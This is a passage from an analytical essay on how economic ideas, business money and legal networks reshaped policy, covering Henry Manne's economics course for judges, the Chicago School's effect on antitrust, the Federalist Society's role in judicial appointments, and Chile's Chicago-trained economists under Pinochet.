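*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026) estimated how Manne's course changed judges' decisions. According to their October 2024 manuscript, they matched attendance records to about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

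The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences because the judges who attended already differed from those who didn't, and the two groups were changing at different rates. Suppose Judge A attends in 1980 and Judge B in 1984. Between the late 1970s and 1982, A's rate of voting against federal agencies rises from 40 to 55 percent, while B's rises from 45 to 50. B had not yet taken the course, so the method subtracts B's 5-point rise from A's 15-point rise and attributes the remaining 10 points to attendance. This is correct only if A's votes would otherwise have changed as much as B's, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

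The model applies the same subtraction to all the judges at once:

decision = judge effect + court-and-year effect + γ × (1 after the judge attends, 0 before) + error

As in the study of state think tanks, the first two terms account for lasting differences and shared changes, and γ is the estimated effect of the course.

Two facts make the assumption more believable. Appeals courts assign cases to three-judge panels more or less at random, so trained and untrained judges on the same court hear similar cases. Manne's center admitted judges in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places. Judges who applied late had to wait for another session, so the year they attended was partly a matter of chance. Party affiliation did not predict when a judge attended, though age did.

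Ash and colleagues scored how close the language of each opinion was to a short list of economics terms, such as "externalities" and "transaction costs", using software that places words with similar meanings close together. In the years after the course, judges' opinions moved toward economics by about 0.3 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions normally vary. The effect was nearly 0.5 before 1987, when fewer lawyers knew the subject, and it disappeared in the long run. Judges did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have learned to reason about costs and incentives but not to analyze data.

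The judges also became more likely to vote against labor agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency. Ash and colleagues describe the increase as 15 percent, but the estimates in their main results are 16 to 17 percentage points. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes, perhaps because Friedman regularly opened his lectures with the case for legalizing drugs.

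The result on agency votes is less secure than its size suggests. In three of the four versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already changing in the three years before they took the course. This trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may already have been turning conservative and chosen the course for that reason. The effects on agency votes and on language also disappear when the analysis gives equal weight to each case rather than to each year of a judge's work.

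Ash and colleagues also suggest that the program could account for 10 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism. They multiply a 5-point effect on conservative votes in labor and regulation cases by the 40 percent of appeals judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the margin of error for the 5-point effect is about −9 to +19 points, so the 10 percent figure is little more than an illustration.

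The evidence is thinnest on antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money. The sample for the years around attendance contained only about 100 antitrust cases, and most of the estimates were noisy or close to zero. The main short-run estimate is a 1 percentage point increase in trained judges' likelihood of voting against the party bringing an antitrust claim, with a margin of error of about 30 points in either direction. A few long-run estimates are larger and statistically significant. Ash, Chen and Naidu listed laxer antitrust enforcement among their findings in the abstract of their 2022 working paper, but left it out of the abstract of the published article.

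They do give an example of an antitrust opinion by a trained judge, Henry Friendly's 1985 opinion in *Square D v. Niagara Frontier*, which denied shippers triple damages from carriers for fixing rates. It is a poor example because a 1922 Supreme Court precedent bound Friendly, and he explained at length why he doubted that precedent.

Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges because it is a rigorous discipline. Even a judge who suspects a lecturer's motives can learn from the lecture if professional standards oblige the lecturer to report whatever the analysis shows. But the course also brought judges into a social network. The center kept sending them material and invitations, and Republican appointees who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, an association of conservative lawyers. The study had no comparison group of judges who spent two weeks together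 studying another subject, so it cannot separate the effect of learning economics from the effect of joining the network.

### The case for business influence

Lancieri and colleagues, including Eric Posner and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago, doubt that ideas drove the change in antitrust at all. They report that the Justice Department brought at least 221 cases over monopolization, exclusionary practices and restrictions on dealers or suppliers from 1955 to 1979, and 22 from 1980 to 1997. Its cases against Fortune 500 companies fell from an average of 21 a year to 6.

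They found no sign that voters had asked for weaker antitrust enforcement. No president campaigned for it, and Congress reduced enforcement only by cutting the agencies' budgets. Few nominees told senators that they wanted less enforcement. Bork did defend his views in 1987, and the Senate rejected him for the Supreme Court, although mainly for other reasons. David Souter assured senators in 1990 that antitrust law should leave room for small businesses to emerge, but as a justice he voted against the smaller company in 18 of 19 private antitrust cases.

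They also ask why courts stopped following the economists. By the 1980s and 1990s, scholars using game theory had shown that many of the practices the Chicago School defended could harm competition. Their view had largely prevailed in universities, but courts took little notice. If judges had simply been following the best available research, they should have changed their minds again.

Large companies had a strong reason to want weaker enforcement. Their pre-tax return on assets had peaked at 16 percent in 1966 and averaged 9.4 percent in the first six years of the 1970s. Imports were growing, and the government was trying to break up IBM and AT&T. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer, urged the US Chamber of Commerce to make business a political force. President Nixon appointed him to the Supreme Court, where he wrote the *Sylvania* opinion. Corporate campaign committees soon outnumbered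 those of labor unions. After the mid-1970s, almost two-thirds of departing antitrust officials went directly to large companies or the law firms that defended them.

Lancieri and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that lobbying reduced enforcement. Their closest evidence is a study of 370 mergers from 2008 to 2014, in which firms that had increased their lobbying beforehand got more favorable reviews. But those mergers came more than thirty years after the change they want to explain. They also show that profits took a growing share of the economy while productivity growth slowed, but businesses can benefit from a policy they did not bring about.

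Fox, a law professor who praises their findings on corporate influence, disputes that judges and regulators misled the Senate. Muris and Nuechterlein, in *Chicago and Its Discontents*, reject the premise that Chicago broke with earlier thinking. Muris (2020), a former FTC chairman, points to Harvard scholars such as Phillip Areeda, who wanted many of the same changes. Hovenkamp and Scott Morton, in *Framing the Chicago School*, take a position between the two camps. They agree that economically weak decisions from the 1960s were easy to criticize and that overturning them probably helped consumers, which won over most academic economists. But they call the appeal to economics "a means to an end", because the school's members rejected later research that supported more enforcement.

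The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. Replying to critics, Eric Posner restated the claim to say that big business "seized upon, funded, and advanced" doubts that scholars already had. Manne's letters to eleven corporations fit this description. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Lancieri and colleagues grant that intellectual currents also mattered.

### The neo-Brandeisian challenge

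In the late 2010s a group of younger scholars and officials set out to reverse the change, starting with the ideas behind it. People call them neo-Brandeisians after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who had warned about the political power of large companies. Lina Khan, the best known of them, argued in *The Ideological Roots of America's Market Power Problem* (2018) that the country could not fix its monopoly problem without confronting the Chicago School's assumptions. President Biden made her chair of the FTC in 2021.

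Members of the movement reached office much faster than the Chicago scholars had, and they changed the policies that officials could change. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department issued merger guidelines with stricter limits on concentration, citing *Brown Shoe* in support, since the Supreme Court has never overruled it. The FTC also revived a 1936 law against price discrimination that it had barely used for decades. Khan's Republican successor kept the merger guidelines when he took over in 2025.

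The courts have changed less. A new administration can rewrite guidelines in a year or two, but federal judges serve for life and follow precedent. Precedents such as *Sylvania* still bind lower-court judges in 2026, and plaintiffs still generally have to show harm to competition through prices, output, quality or innovation. In 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, but the Justice Department had filed that case in 2020, before the neo-Brandeisians took office. The judge later refused to make Google sell its browser. In November 2025 another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta.

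### Applying the four checks

The Chicago scholars' ideas fit the timing of the decline in federal antitrust cases better than Manne's program does. The scholars had published much of their criticism by the end of the 1960s. Vivek Ghosal, whose work Lancieri and colleagues cite, dates the fall in the Justice Department's civil antitrust cases to 1972 and in its merger cases to 1974. No judge had taken Manne's course by then, so it cannot have started the decline, though the course may have made the courts more willing to accept it.

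The study of Manne's judges provides a much stronger comparison than the one between states with more and less active think tanks. It supports the view that economics training changed how judges wrote, at least for a few years, and probably how they voted in labor and environmental cases. The comparison is too imprecise to show whether the training had an effect in antitrust cases.

Documents link the scholars to the law fairly directly. Powell cited Bork and Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, in *Sylvania*. In December 1980 Richard Posner and the Chicago economist George Stigler sent Reagan's transition team a memorandum, "Throttling Back on Antitrust". They advised the new administration to work through appointments and budgets rather than Congress, to avoid antagonizing "politically influential constituencies". The administration did roughly that, although Lancieri and colleagues say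 it is unclear whether the memorandum had any influence.

Business pressure is the most serious alternative explanation for the change, but it doesn't easily explain which kinds of enforcement survived. While other cases fell, the Justice Department's criminal antitrust cases, mostly over price-fixing, rose from an average of 21 a year before 1980 to 61 afterward. Chicago scholars had recommended pursuing price-fixing and bringing fewer cases of other kinds. Companies that wanted less enforcement would have had no reason to ask for more criminal cases, though the increase may have hurt the largest companies little, because most of the new defendants were small. The scholars probably determined which rules the courts gave up, while business money helped their ideas spread and last after economists had moved on.

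## Building a network of conservative lawyers through the Federalist Society

Henry Manne taught economics to sitting judges, while other conservatives wanted to influence who became a judge and which cases the courts heard. Their most important organization is the Federalist Society, which law students founded in 1982. *The consistency of Federalist Society-affiliated U.S. supreme court justices* (Komatsu and Collins, 2025) counts all six of the Supreme Court's conservative justices as affiliated with the society. Conservatives had tried a different method of winning in court during the 1970s and mostly failed.

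### Law firms that depended on local business

In 1973 several lawyers left the administration of Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to start the Pacific Legal Foundation, a nonprofit law firm intended to help defend the state against liberal groups' lawsuits over its welfare policies. According to Decker, in *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change*, its first money came from the construction magnate J. Simon Fluor. Similar firms soon opened in other regions, including the Southeast, New England and the Mountain States. Lewis Powell had urged companies to fight in the courts as liberals did in a 1971 memorandum to the Chamber of Commerce, which helped persuade business leaders to fund these firms.

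Steven Teles, who wrote the history of the movement that Open Philanthropy summarizes, thinks organizing the firms by region was a mistake. Because each firm specialized in a place, none became expert in an area of law. Their donors were local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when a regulation protected their own companies. The firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits, so they could delay the other side but had few goals of their own.

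The Pacific Legal Foundation did better than most because within a year it moved from defense to suing government agencies on behalf of landowners. Its main target was the California Coastal Commission, which gave beachfront owners permission to build only if they let the public cross their land. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that this practice violated the Constitution. But Decker notes that the firm never turned ordinary Californians against the commission, and a Republican governor later signed a law that gave the commission more power.

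### The Horowitz report

In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a conservative donor, on why the conservative firms were losing. He thought liberal firms won partly because many federal judges sympathized with them, but also because they had brilliant staff and chose their cases well. He recommended that conservatives:

- make a moral case for their views, so that young lawyers would no longer assume that caring people were on the left
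- organize by legal issue instead of by region
- put most of their organizations in or near Washington
- rely less on business, and find clients other than large corporations
- compete with liberals for law students at universities
- hire abler lawyers who believed in the cause
- work toward long-term intellectual goals and spend less on things that were easy to count, such as amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court)
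- get a say in the selection of judges.

Donors followed most of this advice. They withdrew money from the activities Horowitz criticized, and by the 1990s they were funding the Federalist Society and a second generation of law firms. Two of these, the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), had offices in or near Washington and specialized in particular constitutional questions. Donors also gave the lawyers more freedom to choose their own cases. Teles judges that no first-generation firm came close to these two firms' record of winning important Supreme Court cases. However, conservative groups kept filing amicus briefs and needed another two decades to gain real control over the choice of judges.

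Daley (2024), in *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement*, argues that to understand how conservatives captured the courts, people should start with Horowitz rather than Powell. That probably gives Horowitz's report too much credit, because Teles mentions less famous reports that reached similar conclusions at the time. Donors might well have changed course without Horowitz.

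### How the society works

The founders were conservative students who felt isolated at mostly liberal law schools. Robert Bork, the antitrust scholar, advised the first chapter at Yale. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *How liberal Law School professors fueled rise of Federalist Society* (2026), the journalist Peter Canellos says the society welcomed people who were angry about business regulation, abortion or affirmative action, and did not ask them to agree with each other. Members of Critical Legal Studies, a radical left-wing movement at the same schools, worried by contrast that moderates would make their movement meaningless. Morton Blackwell, a Republican organizer, advised the society early on to concentrate on who studied law and who became a judge.

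Teles identifies four things the society does for the wider movement, although it files no lawsuits and takes no official positions on policy. It recruits through chapters, which now exist at every law school affiliated with the American Bar Association. It improves members' skills, since students who run a chapter or debate a liberal professor gain practice and confidence. The debates also make conservative ideas more respectable, because a well-known opponent who agrees to argue against an idea treats it as worth answering. It also introduces members to each other, which Teles considers perhaps the most important function. A lawyer starting a new firm can quickly find colleagues, clients and donors through the society. Every conservative legal group benefits from these contacts, but none would have had enough reason to build the network for itself.

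In *Ideas with Consequences* (2015), political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky adapts Peter Haas's concept of an epistemic community to explain what the network does for members who become judges. A judge who wants to overturn a precedent has to publish reasons that other lawyers will take seriously. Scholars in the network develop these reasons in articles and at conferences, and litigators put them into briefs, where judges and their clerks find them. Many of the arguments rely on originalism, the theory that the Constitution means what it meant to the people who wrote and ratified it.

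Hollis-Brusky also thinks the network gives judges an audience. Life tenure frees federal judges from having to please voters or the president who appointed them, but they may still want the respect of people they have known since law school. Members of the society have said they try to keep justices "in check" by praising or criticizing their opinions. Komatsu and Collins point to a cruder incentive, the expensive gifts and vacations that rich conservatives have given Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas. The audience's influence is hard to measure, because a judge who already agrees with the audience would vote the same way without it. The influence also has limits. Chief Justice John Roberts, whom Komatsu and Collins count as an affiliate, voted to uphold President Obama's health care law in 2012, although he must have known how angry conservatives would be.

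### One member's path to the bench

Whitney Hermandorfer was the first judge the Senate confirmed in President Trump's second term. She and the four other nominees in his first group had all belonged to the Federalist Society since law school or the start of their careers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025).

After law school, Hermandorfer worked as a clerk, a young lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, usually for a year. MS NOW's *Republicans confirm the first judge of Trump's second term* lists clerkships with Brett Kavanaugh, when he was an appeals court judge, and with Justices Alito and Amy Coney Barrett. All three are affiliated with the society. She then ran a unit in the Tennessee attorney general's office that handled important lawsuits. She defended the state's abortion ban and challenged a Biden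 administration rule barring discrimination against transgender students. Trump met her in 2025, when she was 38, and nominated her to a federal appeals court. She had practiced law for six years and had never been the lead lawyer in a case that went to trial.

Nobody has shown that the society got her any of these jobs. She had clerked for two Supreme Court justices, which would have made her an obvious candidate for any Republican president. But the judges who hired her were also part of the network, and each job gave conservatives a record to judge her by. The membership itself may also have helped. In *The Influence of Federalist Society Affiliation on Senator Voting*, Bird, King and McGee (2025) argue from 35,602 roll-call votes that membership gives senators an informative and easy-to-obtain signal about a nominee.

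### Control of appointments

Since the 2000s, federal courts have changed the law on abortion, guns, affirmative action and the powers of federal agencies. The usual explanation is that conservatives gained control over who became a judge.

Republican presidents' own appointees had often disappointed them. Powell himself voted for the constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), and David Souter, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, frequently voted with the liberals. In 2005 President George W. Bush nominated his own lawyer, Harriet Miers, who had little record on constitutional questions. Conservatives revolted, and he replaced her with Alito. The Nation (2025) says the society led the revolt, though officially it took no position. Leonard Leo, the society's executive vice president, advised the White House on the confirmations of Roberts and Alito.

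Leo's greatest opportunity came in 2016. Justice Antonin Scalia died that February, and Republican senators refused to consider President Obama's nominee, leaving the next president to fill the seat. Many conservatives did not trust Trump to choose well. Trump met Leo in March and later promised judges "all picked by the Federalist Society" (LXG Politics, *Who Is Leonard Leo and Why Did Trump Call Him a 'Sleazebag'?*, 2025). Trump also published a list of people he might appoint to the Supreme Court, which was unusual for a candidate. Leo suggested names for it, as did the Heritage Foundation and Don McGahn, a society member who became Trump's White House counsel, according to an account on the Constitutional Accountability Center's website. Neil Gorsuch and Kavanaugh appeared on later versions, and Leo took leave from the society to advise on both men's confirmations. Of the first 30 judges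 Trump appointed to the appeals courts, 25 were current or former society members.

The list brought Trump the support of conservatives who doubted him, and it gave Leo more influence over appointments than an adviser outside government normally has. The industrialist Barre Seid later gave Leo $1.6 billion to spend as he wished.

### The lawyers who brought the cases

Courts can only decide the cases that people bring them. According to ProPublica, Leo realized decades ago that a conservative majority on the Supreme Court would not be enough. The movement also needed the right plaintiffs, and lower-court judges whose rulings would bring cases to the Court.

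*Conservative Legal Advocacy Organizations and Constitutional Change in the Roberts Court* (Southworth, 2025) makes this argument in detail. Southworth interviewed 52 lawyers on both sides of the dispute over campaign spending, where the Court almost completely changed the law. In the early 1970s, a Yale professor and his student argued in pamphlets for a conservative think tank that limits on campaign spending restricted free speech. The Court accepted part of their argument in 1976 but left limits on donations in place.

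The next step depended on amicus briefs, which Horowitz would soon dismiss as ineffective. In 1978 a bank challenged a Massachusetts law that restricted corporate spending on ballot measures. Several of the new regional law firms filed briefs arguing that the public had a right to hear what corporations had to say. Powell used this argument in his opinion for a 5–4 majority and wrote that the value of speech does not depend on who is speaking.

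Opponents of spending limits quoted Powell's words in a 1990 case about elections for state office. They lost, but Scalia and Anthony Kennedy dissented so strongly that lawyers knew both justices wanted to hear more. Over the next 20 years these lawyers looked for sympathetic plaintiffs and brought one small case after another, a method they copied from the civil rights lawyers who had fought segregation. A Federalist Society group on election law gave them a place to develop arguments and coordinate. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Court overruled the 1990 decision and held that corporations could spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its opinion cited briefs by several of the groups.

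One comparison suggests that appointments mattered more than the lawyers' skill. In 2003 an impressive legal team assembled by the Republican senator Mitch McConnell asked the Court to strike down a new campaign finance law, and lost 5–4 on the main provisions. In 2006 Alito replaced Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted to uphold them. Challengers to campaign finance laws then won nearly every case, including *Citizens United*, which they won 5–4. Their arguments had improved somewhat, but the replacement of one justice is enough to explain the change in results.

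The lawyers' contribution is easier to see in what the Court decided than in which side won. Without years of smaller cases, the new majority might have had no suitable case in 2010 and less precedent to build on. Southworth says it is hard to know how much the groups influenced the law. She also points out that originalism never suited this campaign well. Bork had written in 1971 that the framers seemed to have no coherent theory of free speech. The conservative justices reached the result anyway, which suggests the theory most closely associated with the society was not essential to the movement's success.

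### How members vote as judges

Komatsu and Collins analyzed almost 25,000 votes that Supreme Court justices cast from 1986 to 2022. They wanted to know whether affiliated justices were more conservative than others and whether they were more predictable. Their model estimates both at once:

probability of a conservative vote = Φ(lean ÷ unpredictability)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose two justices both have a lean of 0.5. If the first has an unpredictability of 1, she votes conservatively 69 percent of the time. If the second has an unpredictability of 0.8, he does so 73 percent of the time, because fewer of his votes depart from his usual views.

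Researchers found that justices affiliated with the Federalist Society were about 9.5 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote than other justices, even after adjusting for a separate measure of each justice's ideology. Among Republican appointees, the difference was 11 points. Affiliates were also more predictable.

These figures rest on only seven affiliated justices, and the comparison group is a poor match. Eight Republican appointees without ties to the society served during those years, and six of them joined the Court before the society existed. One of those six was William Brennan, a leading liberal whom President Eisenhower appointed in 1956. A difference between Brennan and Alito is better evidence of how Republican presidents' choices changed over 50 years than of the society's effect on Alito.

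Appeals courts have many more judges, and Scherer and Miller found that members there were also significantly more conservative than nonmembers. But neither study can separate the society's effect on its members from differences in who joins. Researchers could compare how Manne's judges voted before and after his course, but most judges in the Federalist Society joined long before they became judges, so they have no earlier votes to compare. Komatsu and Collins acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not establish how affiliation and voting are connected.

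### Trump's break with the society

In May 2025 a panel of judges, including one Trump had appointed, ruled against his tariffs. The ABA Journal reported that a group with ties to Leo was among those suing over them. Trump responded in a post that called Leo a "sleazebag" and complained of the society's "bad advice". According to Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025), he wrote that he had relied on it because "I was new to Washington". The quarrel predated the tariffs, because Leo and the society had not supported Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election.

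Yet Trump has kept appointing the society's members. *Trump's new approach to picking judges*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that 29 of the first 36 judges confirmed in his second term were current or former members. That is 81 percent, about the same share as among his early appeals court appointees. A former Republican Senate aide explained that the society still has the young conservative lawyers the administration wants. Conservatives interviewed for *Can Trump Usurp the Federalist Society?*, by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, doubted that anyone could replace it.

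The society has lost influence over which members get the jobs. The White House counsel's office now vets candidates, with advice from allies such as America First Legal, which Trump's aide Stephen Miller founded. At least six of nine appeals court nominees had worked for Trump or his administration, and some had been his personal lawyers. When nearly every ambitious conservative law student joins the society, a president can no longer infer much from membership about whether a judge will support him.

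The judges from Trump's first term have continued to rule against him in important cases. In 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let him fire Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve Board. Paul Clement, a prominent conservative lawyer, was on the winning side, according to KJZZ's *Conservative super-lawyer squares up for his latest Supreme Court argument* (2026). In June the Court held that nearly all children born on American soil are citizens. Members discussed that ruling at an event announced in The Federalist Society's *The Future of Birthright Citizenship* (2026). Six of the nine justices are affiliates of the Society, so when all nine vote, a majority against Trump must include at least two of them. Members disagree among themselves about such rulings. Neomi Rao, a judge whom Trump appointed, replied "Not any more" when Clement told an appeals court that he still believed in strong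 presidential power.

The society's ties to the party have survived the quarrel. Alito and Secretary of State Marco Rubio both spoke at its convention in November 2026, days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. By December 2 the Senate had confirmed Trump's 300th judge, bringing his second-term total to about 66. Global Rift's *Trump Has 300 Judges. The Senate Is Still Confirming More* (2026) attributes the slower pace mainly to fewer retirements. From January 3, 2027, a Democratic Senate majority will be able to reject his nominees, whoever recommends them.

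### Applying the four checks

The timing is loosely consistent with the society having influenced the law. Most of the large legal changes came after 2006, when its early members were old enough to be senior judges and officials. But the goal of appointing more conservative judges was older than the society. Richard Nixon had promised to do so in 1968.

Abortion rulings provide a better comparison than the voting studies. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld the core of *Roe* by 5–4. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the majority, but none of them was affiliated with the society. The two affiliates then on the Court, Scalia and Thomas, voted to overturn *Roe*. The five justices who overturned it in 2022 were all affiliates. The society may have changed how these justices thought, or it may have helped presidents find people who already thought that way, which would have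 been enough for the movement's purposes.

The documentary evidence for the Federalist Society is much better than for the Mont Pelerin Society. Trump published his list and said where the names came from, Leo openly worked on confirmations, and judicial nominees report their memberships to the Senate. The briefs in *Citizens United* show how some arguments reached the Court, but not whether the justices needed them.

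**Luck and party politics** are the main other explanations for the Court's conservative majority. Trump filled three Supreme Court seats in four years, while Jimmy Carter filled none in his four. One of Trump's three was open only because the Senate had refused to act in 2016. Presidents of both parties also learned to choose more carefully. Democratic appointees since 1993 have voted reliably with the Court's liberals, although no liberal network has had comparable influence over their selection. Without the society, a Republican president would probably still have found dependable conservatives, but with more effort and perhaps more mistakes like Souter.

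## Training Chilean economists at the University of Chicago

The first group of Chilean economists known in Chile as the Chicago Boys left to train at the University of Chicago in 1956. For the next 17 years, unlike the Federalist Society, they had no political party that wanted to appoint them, and no elected government took up their ideas. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, and less than two years later these economists were running the economy.

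The two main histories are by Chileans who opposed the dictatorship but judge the economists differently. Juan Gabriel Valdés, a political scientist whom the regime exiled, wrote *Pinochet's Economists* (1995) and is deeply critical of them. Sebastian Edwards, an economist who left Chile in 1977, wrote *The Chile Project* (2023). *Milton Friedman Met Pinochet*, a review in The New Republic, argues that Edwards wants to free the market economy from its association with the dictatorship. Edwards studied under one of the Chicago professors involved and worked in the mid-1970s for a bank whose owners gained from the reforms.

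### The agreement with the Catholic University

In the 1950s most Chilean politicians, including many on the right, wanted high tariffs and state support for industry. American officials feared that Chile's economics departments were producing Marxists, and the US ambassador called the one at the University of Chile "a communist nest". In 1953 Albion Patterson, who represented the American foreign aid agency in Chile, began talks about an exchange with Theodore Schultz, the head of economics at Chicago. *Los "Chicago Boys"* (Reinhardt, 2012), a thesis based partly on interviews with the economists, explains that the University of Chile turned the exchange down because its mostly left-wing faculty found Chicago's views too extreme. The Catholic University, where many conservative families sent their sons, wanted a better economics department and accepted.

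Sources date the agreement between the University of Chicago and the Catholic University in Santiago to 1955 or 1956. It ran for three years and the universities renewed it twice, according to *How Chile Was Saved* (Piñera, 2003). The American government paid for it. Chicago sent professors to Santiago, and selected Chilean students received scholarships to Chicago. Sergio de Castro, who became the group's leader, recalled in his *Prólogo* (1992) that the aim was to give the Catholic University at least four well-trained, full-time professors.

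The Chilean journalist Daniel Matamala, who is critical of the group, counts 26 students by 1964. *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context* puts the eventual total at almost 100. Most took master's degrees, and only six Chileans earned a Chicago doctorate in economics before 1973. Their professors taught them that markets usually work better than planners and that governments cause inflation by printing money. Several students applied these lessons to Chile. Rolf Lüders, supervised by Milton Friedman, wrote a monetary history of the country, and de Castro studied the labor market in Santiago. Arnold Harberger, a Chicago professor with a Chilean wife, advised the students and often hosted them at his home.

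Graduates began changing the teaching at the Catholic University in 1958. They soon filled its economics faculty, and de Castro became dean. Valdés writes that they came home with "a sense of mission", while the economists insisted they had learned a science, not an ideology.

### Little influence under elected governments

Montes finds that the group had no influence on the two presidents who governed from 1958 to 1970. One Chicago graduate, Ricardo Ffrench-Davis, held a senior job at the central bank from 1964, but he was a Christian Democrat who later criticized the dictatorship's economic policies.

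The economists' best chance came through business. In 1967 and 1968 they taught a course for leading executives, who then invited them to write a program for Jorge Alessandri, the right's candidate in the 1970 election. Agustín Edwards, the owner of the newspaper *El Mercurio*, financed the think tank where they worked. The economists proposed free prices, lower trade barriers, a capital market and a new pension system. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed but wanted to move much more slowly, which de Castro thought would ruin the plan. Alessandri called the disagreement a matter of semantics and asked everyone to keep helping. De Castro never found out how much of the program Alessandri had accepted.

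Allende, a Marxist, won with 36.2 percent of the vote. His government took over hundreds of companies and fixed more than 3,000 retail prices. The economy grew by 8.9 percent in 1971, but the government covered its deficits by printing money. By 1973 shops were short of goods and inflation had reached 606 percent.

### Writing El Ladrillo

The economists returned to their program while Allende was still in office, and five of them drew up the outline. The group expanded in early 1973 and from March met about one evening a week. They called the result a program of economic development, but readers nicknamed it El Ladrillo, "the brick", because it was heavy. The think tank Centro de Estudios Públicos published it in 1992.

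De Castro says that only one member was in contact with the navy's commanders, and that the others were astonished to learn that the junta had a copy. He adds that the chapters on mining, housing and public works were still drafts on the typist's desk on the day of the coup. But Reinhardt reports that the navy had asked for the plan, and Lüders has said that the coup could not have happened without such a program. De Castro had good reason to play down any link with the conspirators, so his account does not rule out closer ties than he admitted.

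The navy probably received the plan through social connections. Archivo Chile, a left-wing archive, describes a sailing club whose members included Admiral José Toribio Merino, who joined the junta, and Roberto Kelly, a retired officer who later became Pinochet's planning minister. The commanders of the armed forces apparently had copies on their desks the day after the coup.

### Why control came only in 1975

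De Castro became a senior adviser at the economy ministry three days after the coup, as The Brooklyn Rail (2026) reports. For the next year and a half, he and his colleagues could only advise. The ruling officers gave the main posts to other officers and traditional industrialists, and tried to bring inflation down gradually. The navy favored the economists' plan, but some army and air force generals wanted the state to keep directing the economy.

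Gradualism failed to control inflation, which was still 369 percent in 1974, when copper, Chile's main export, was cheap and oil was expensive. *Milton Friedman in Chile* (Edwards and Montes, 2019) attributes the economists' rise to this failure and to their having a coherent set of proposals. General Augusto Pinochet, who was gaining power over the rest of the junta, sided with them.

Many people credit Friedman, who met Pinochet for about 45 minutes in March 1975. He recommended cutting every budget item by 25 percent. He reasoned that the government was printing money worth 10 percent of national income each year, while the public held money worth only about 3 percent. For the public's holdings to stay at 3 percent, prices had to rise by roughly 10 ÷ 3, or 330 percent a year, which was close to the actual rate. Friedman expected severe hardship to last only months.

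Edwards and Montes conclude that Chilean officials were already designing the "shock treatment" before Friedman came to Chile. A magazine reported this at the time, and Pinochet told Friedman that his advice mostly matched a plan already under way. Friedman may still have helped the economists by publicly supporting them. The businessmen who heard him speak were alarmed, and he told them that "very few businessmen truly believe in free enterprise".

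The government announced the National Recovery Plan that April. Jorge Cauas, the finance minister who presented it, had studied at Columbia, not Chicago. De Castro became economy minister the same month and finance minister at the end of 1976. Pablo Baraona ran the central bank before taking over the economy ministry, and Álvaro Bardón succeeded him at the bank. De Castro, Baraona and Bardón had all worked on El Ladrillo.

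They cut spending, slowed the printing of money, and lowered tariffs from as much as 94 percent to a uniform 10 percent. The government stripped labor unions of most of their power and sold most banks and more than 500 companies, many of them to a few conglomerates. It later moved workers' pensions into private accounts and subsidized private schools.

### The economic record

National income fell by 12.9 percent in 1975. By 1977 inflation had fallen to 84 percent and the economy was growing by almost 10 percent a year. Friedman had forecast that the hardship would be brief, but he was wrong about jobs, since unemployment averaged 18 percent over the whole dictatorship.

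In 1979 de Castro's ministry fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar to bring inflation down further. Chilean prices kept rising faster than expected, so exports became expensive and imports cheap, and Chileans borrowed abroad to pay for the difference. In 1982 the government had to devalue. At 60 pesos to the dollar, for example, a firm that owed $1 million would need 60 million pesos to repay it instead of 39 million. Banks collapsed, the economy shrank by about 14 percent and unemployment passed 25 percent. Friedman had long preferred floating currencies, but Montes finds that Friedman supported the fixed rate when he visited Chile again in November 1981.

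Pinochet dismissed de Castro in 1982. After some hesitation he kept the market economy but put more pragmatic ministers in charge of it. Growth averaged almost 7 percent a year from 1984 to 1989, though much of that was recovery. Matamala calculates that growth averaged only 2.9 percent over the full 17 years of Pinochet's rule, while public spending on education fell from 3.8 to 2.5 percent of national income.

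Chile elected a civilian president, Patricio Aylwin, who took office in 1990. His finance minister, Alejandro Foxley, had run an opposition think tank and severely criticized the reforms, yet the new government kept free trade, private investment and an independent central bank. It added trade agreements, and it raised taxes modestly to pay for social programs. Economic growth averaged 7.1 percent a year from 1990 to 1998.

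Poverty fell sharply under democracy, though the figures depend on the poverty line. Edwards and Montes use the World Bank's line and report a fall from 24 percent in 1989 to 5 percent in 2016. Matamala uses a higher Chilean line and reports a fall from 68 percent in 1990 to 8.6 percent in 2017. Inequality fell much less. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, fell from 0.59 in 1989 to 0.49 in 2016.

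Edwards and Montes also compare Chile with Ecuador and Costa Rica. In 1981–85 all three had an income per person of about $3,670. By 2017 Ecuador's was $11,617, Costa Rica's $17,044 and Chile's $24,635. Chile's later growth looks larger because the starting years include its crash, although the debt crisis hurt the other two countries in those years too. Economists disagree about what caused Chile's growth. Joseph Stiglitz attributes the growth after 1985 to markets combined with regulation, and Paul Krugman attributes it to foreign capital and favorable conditions abroad.

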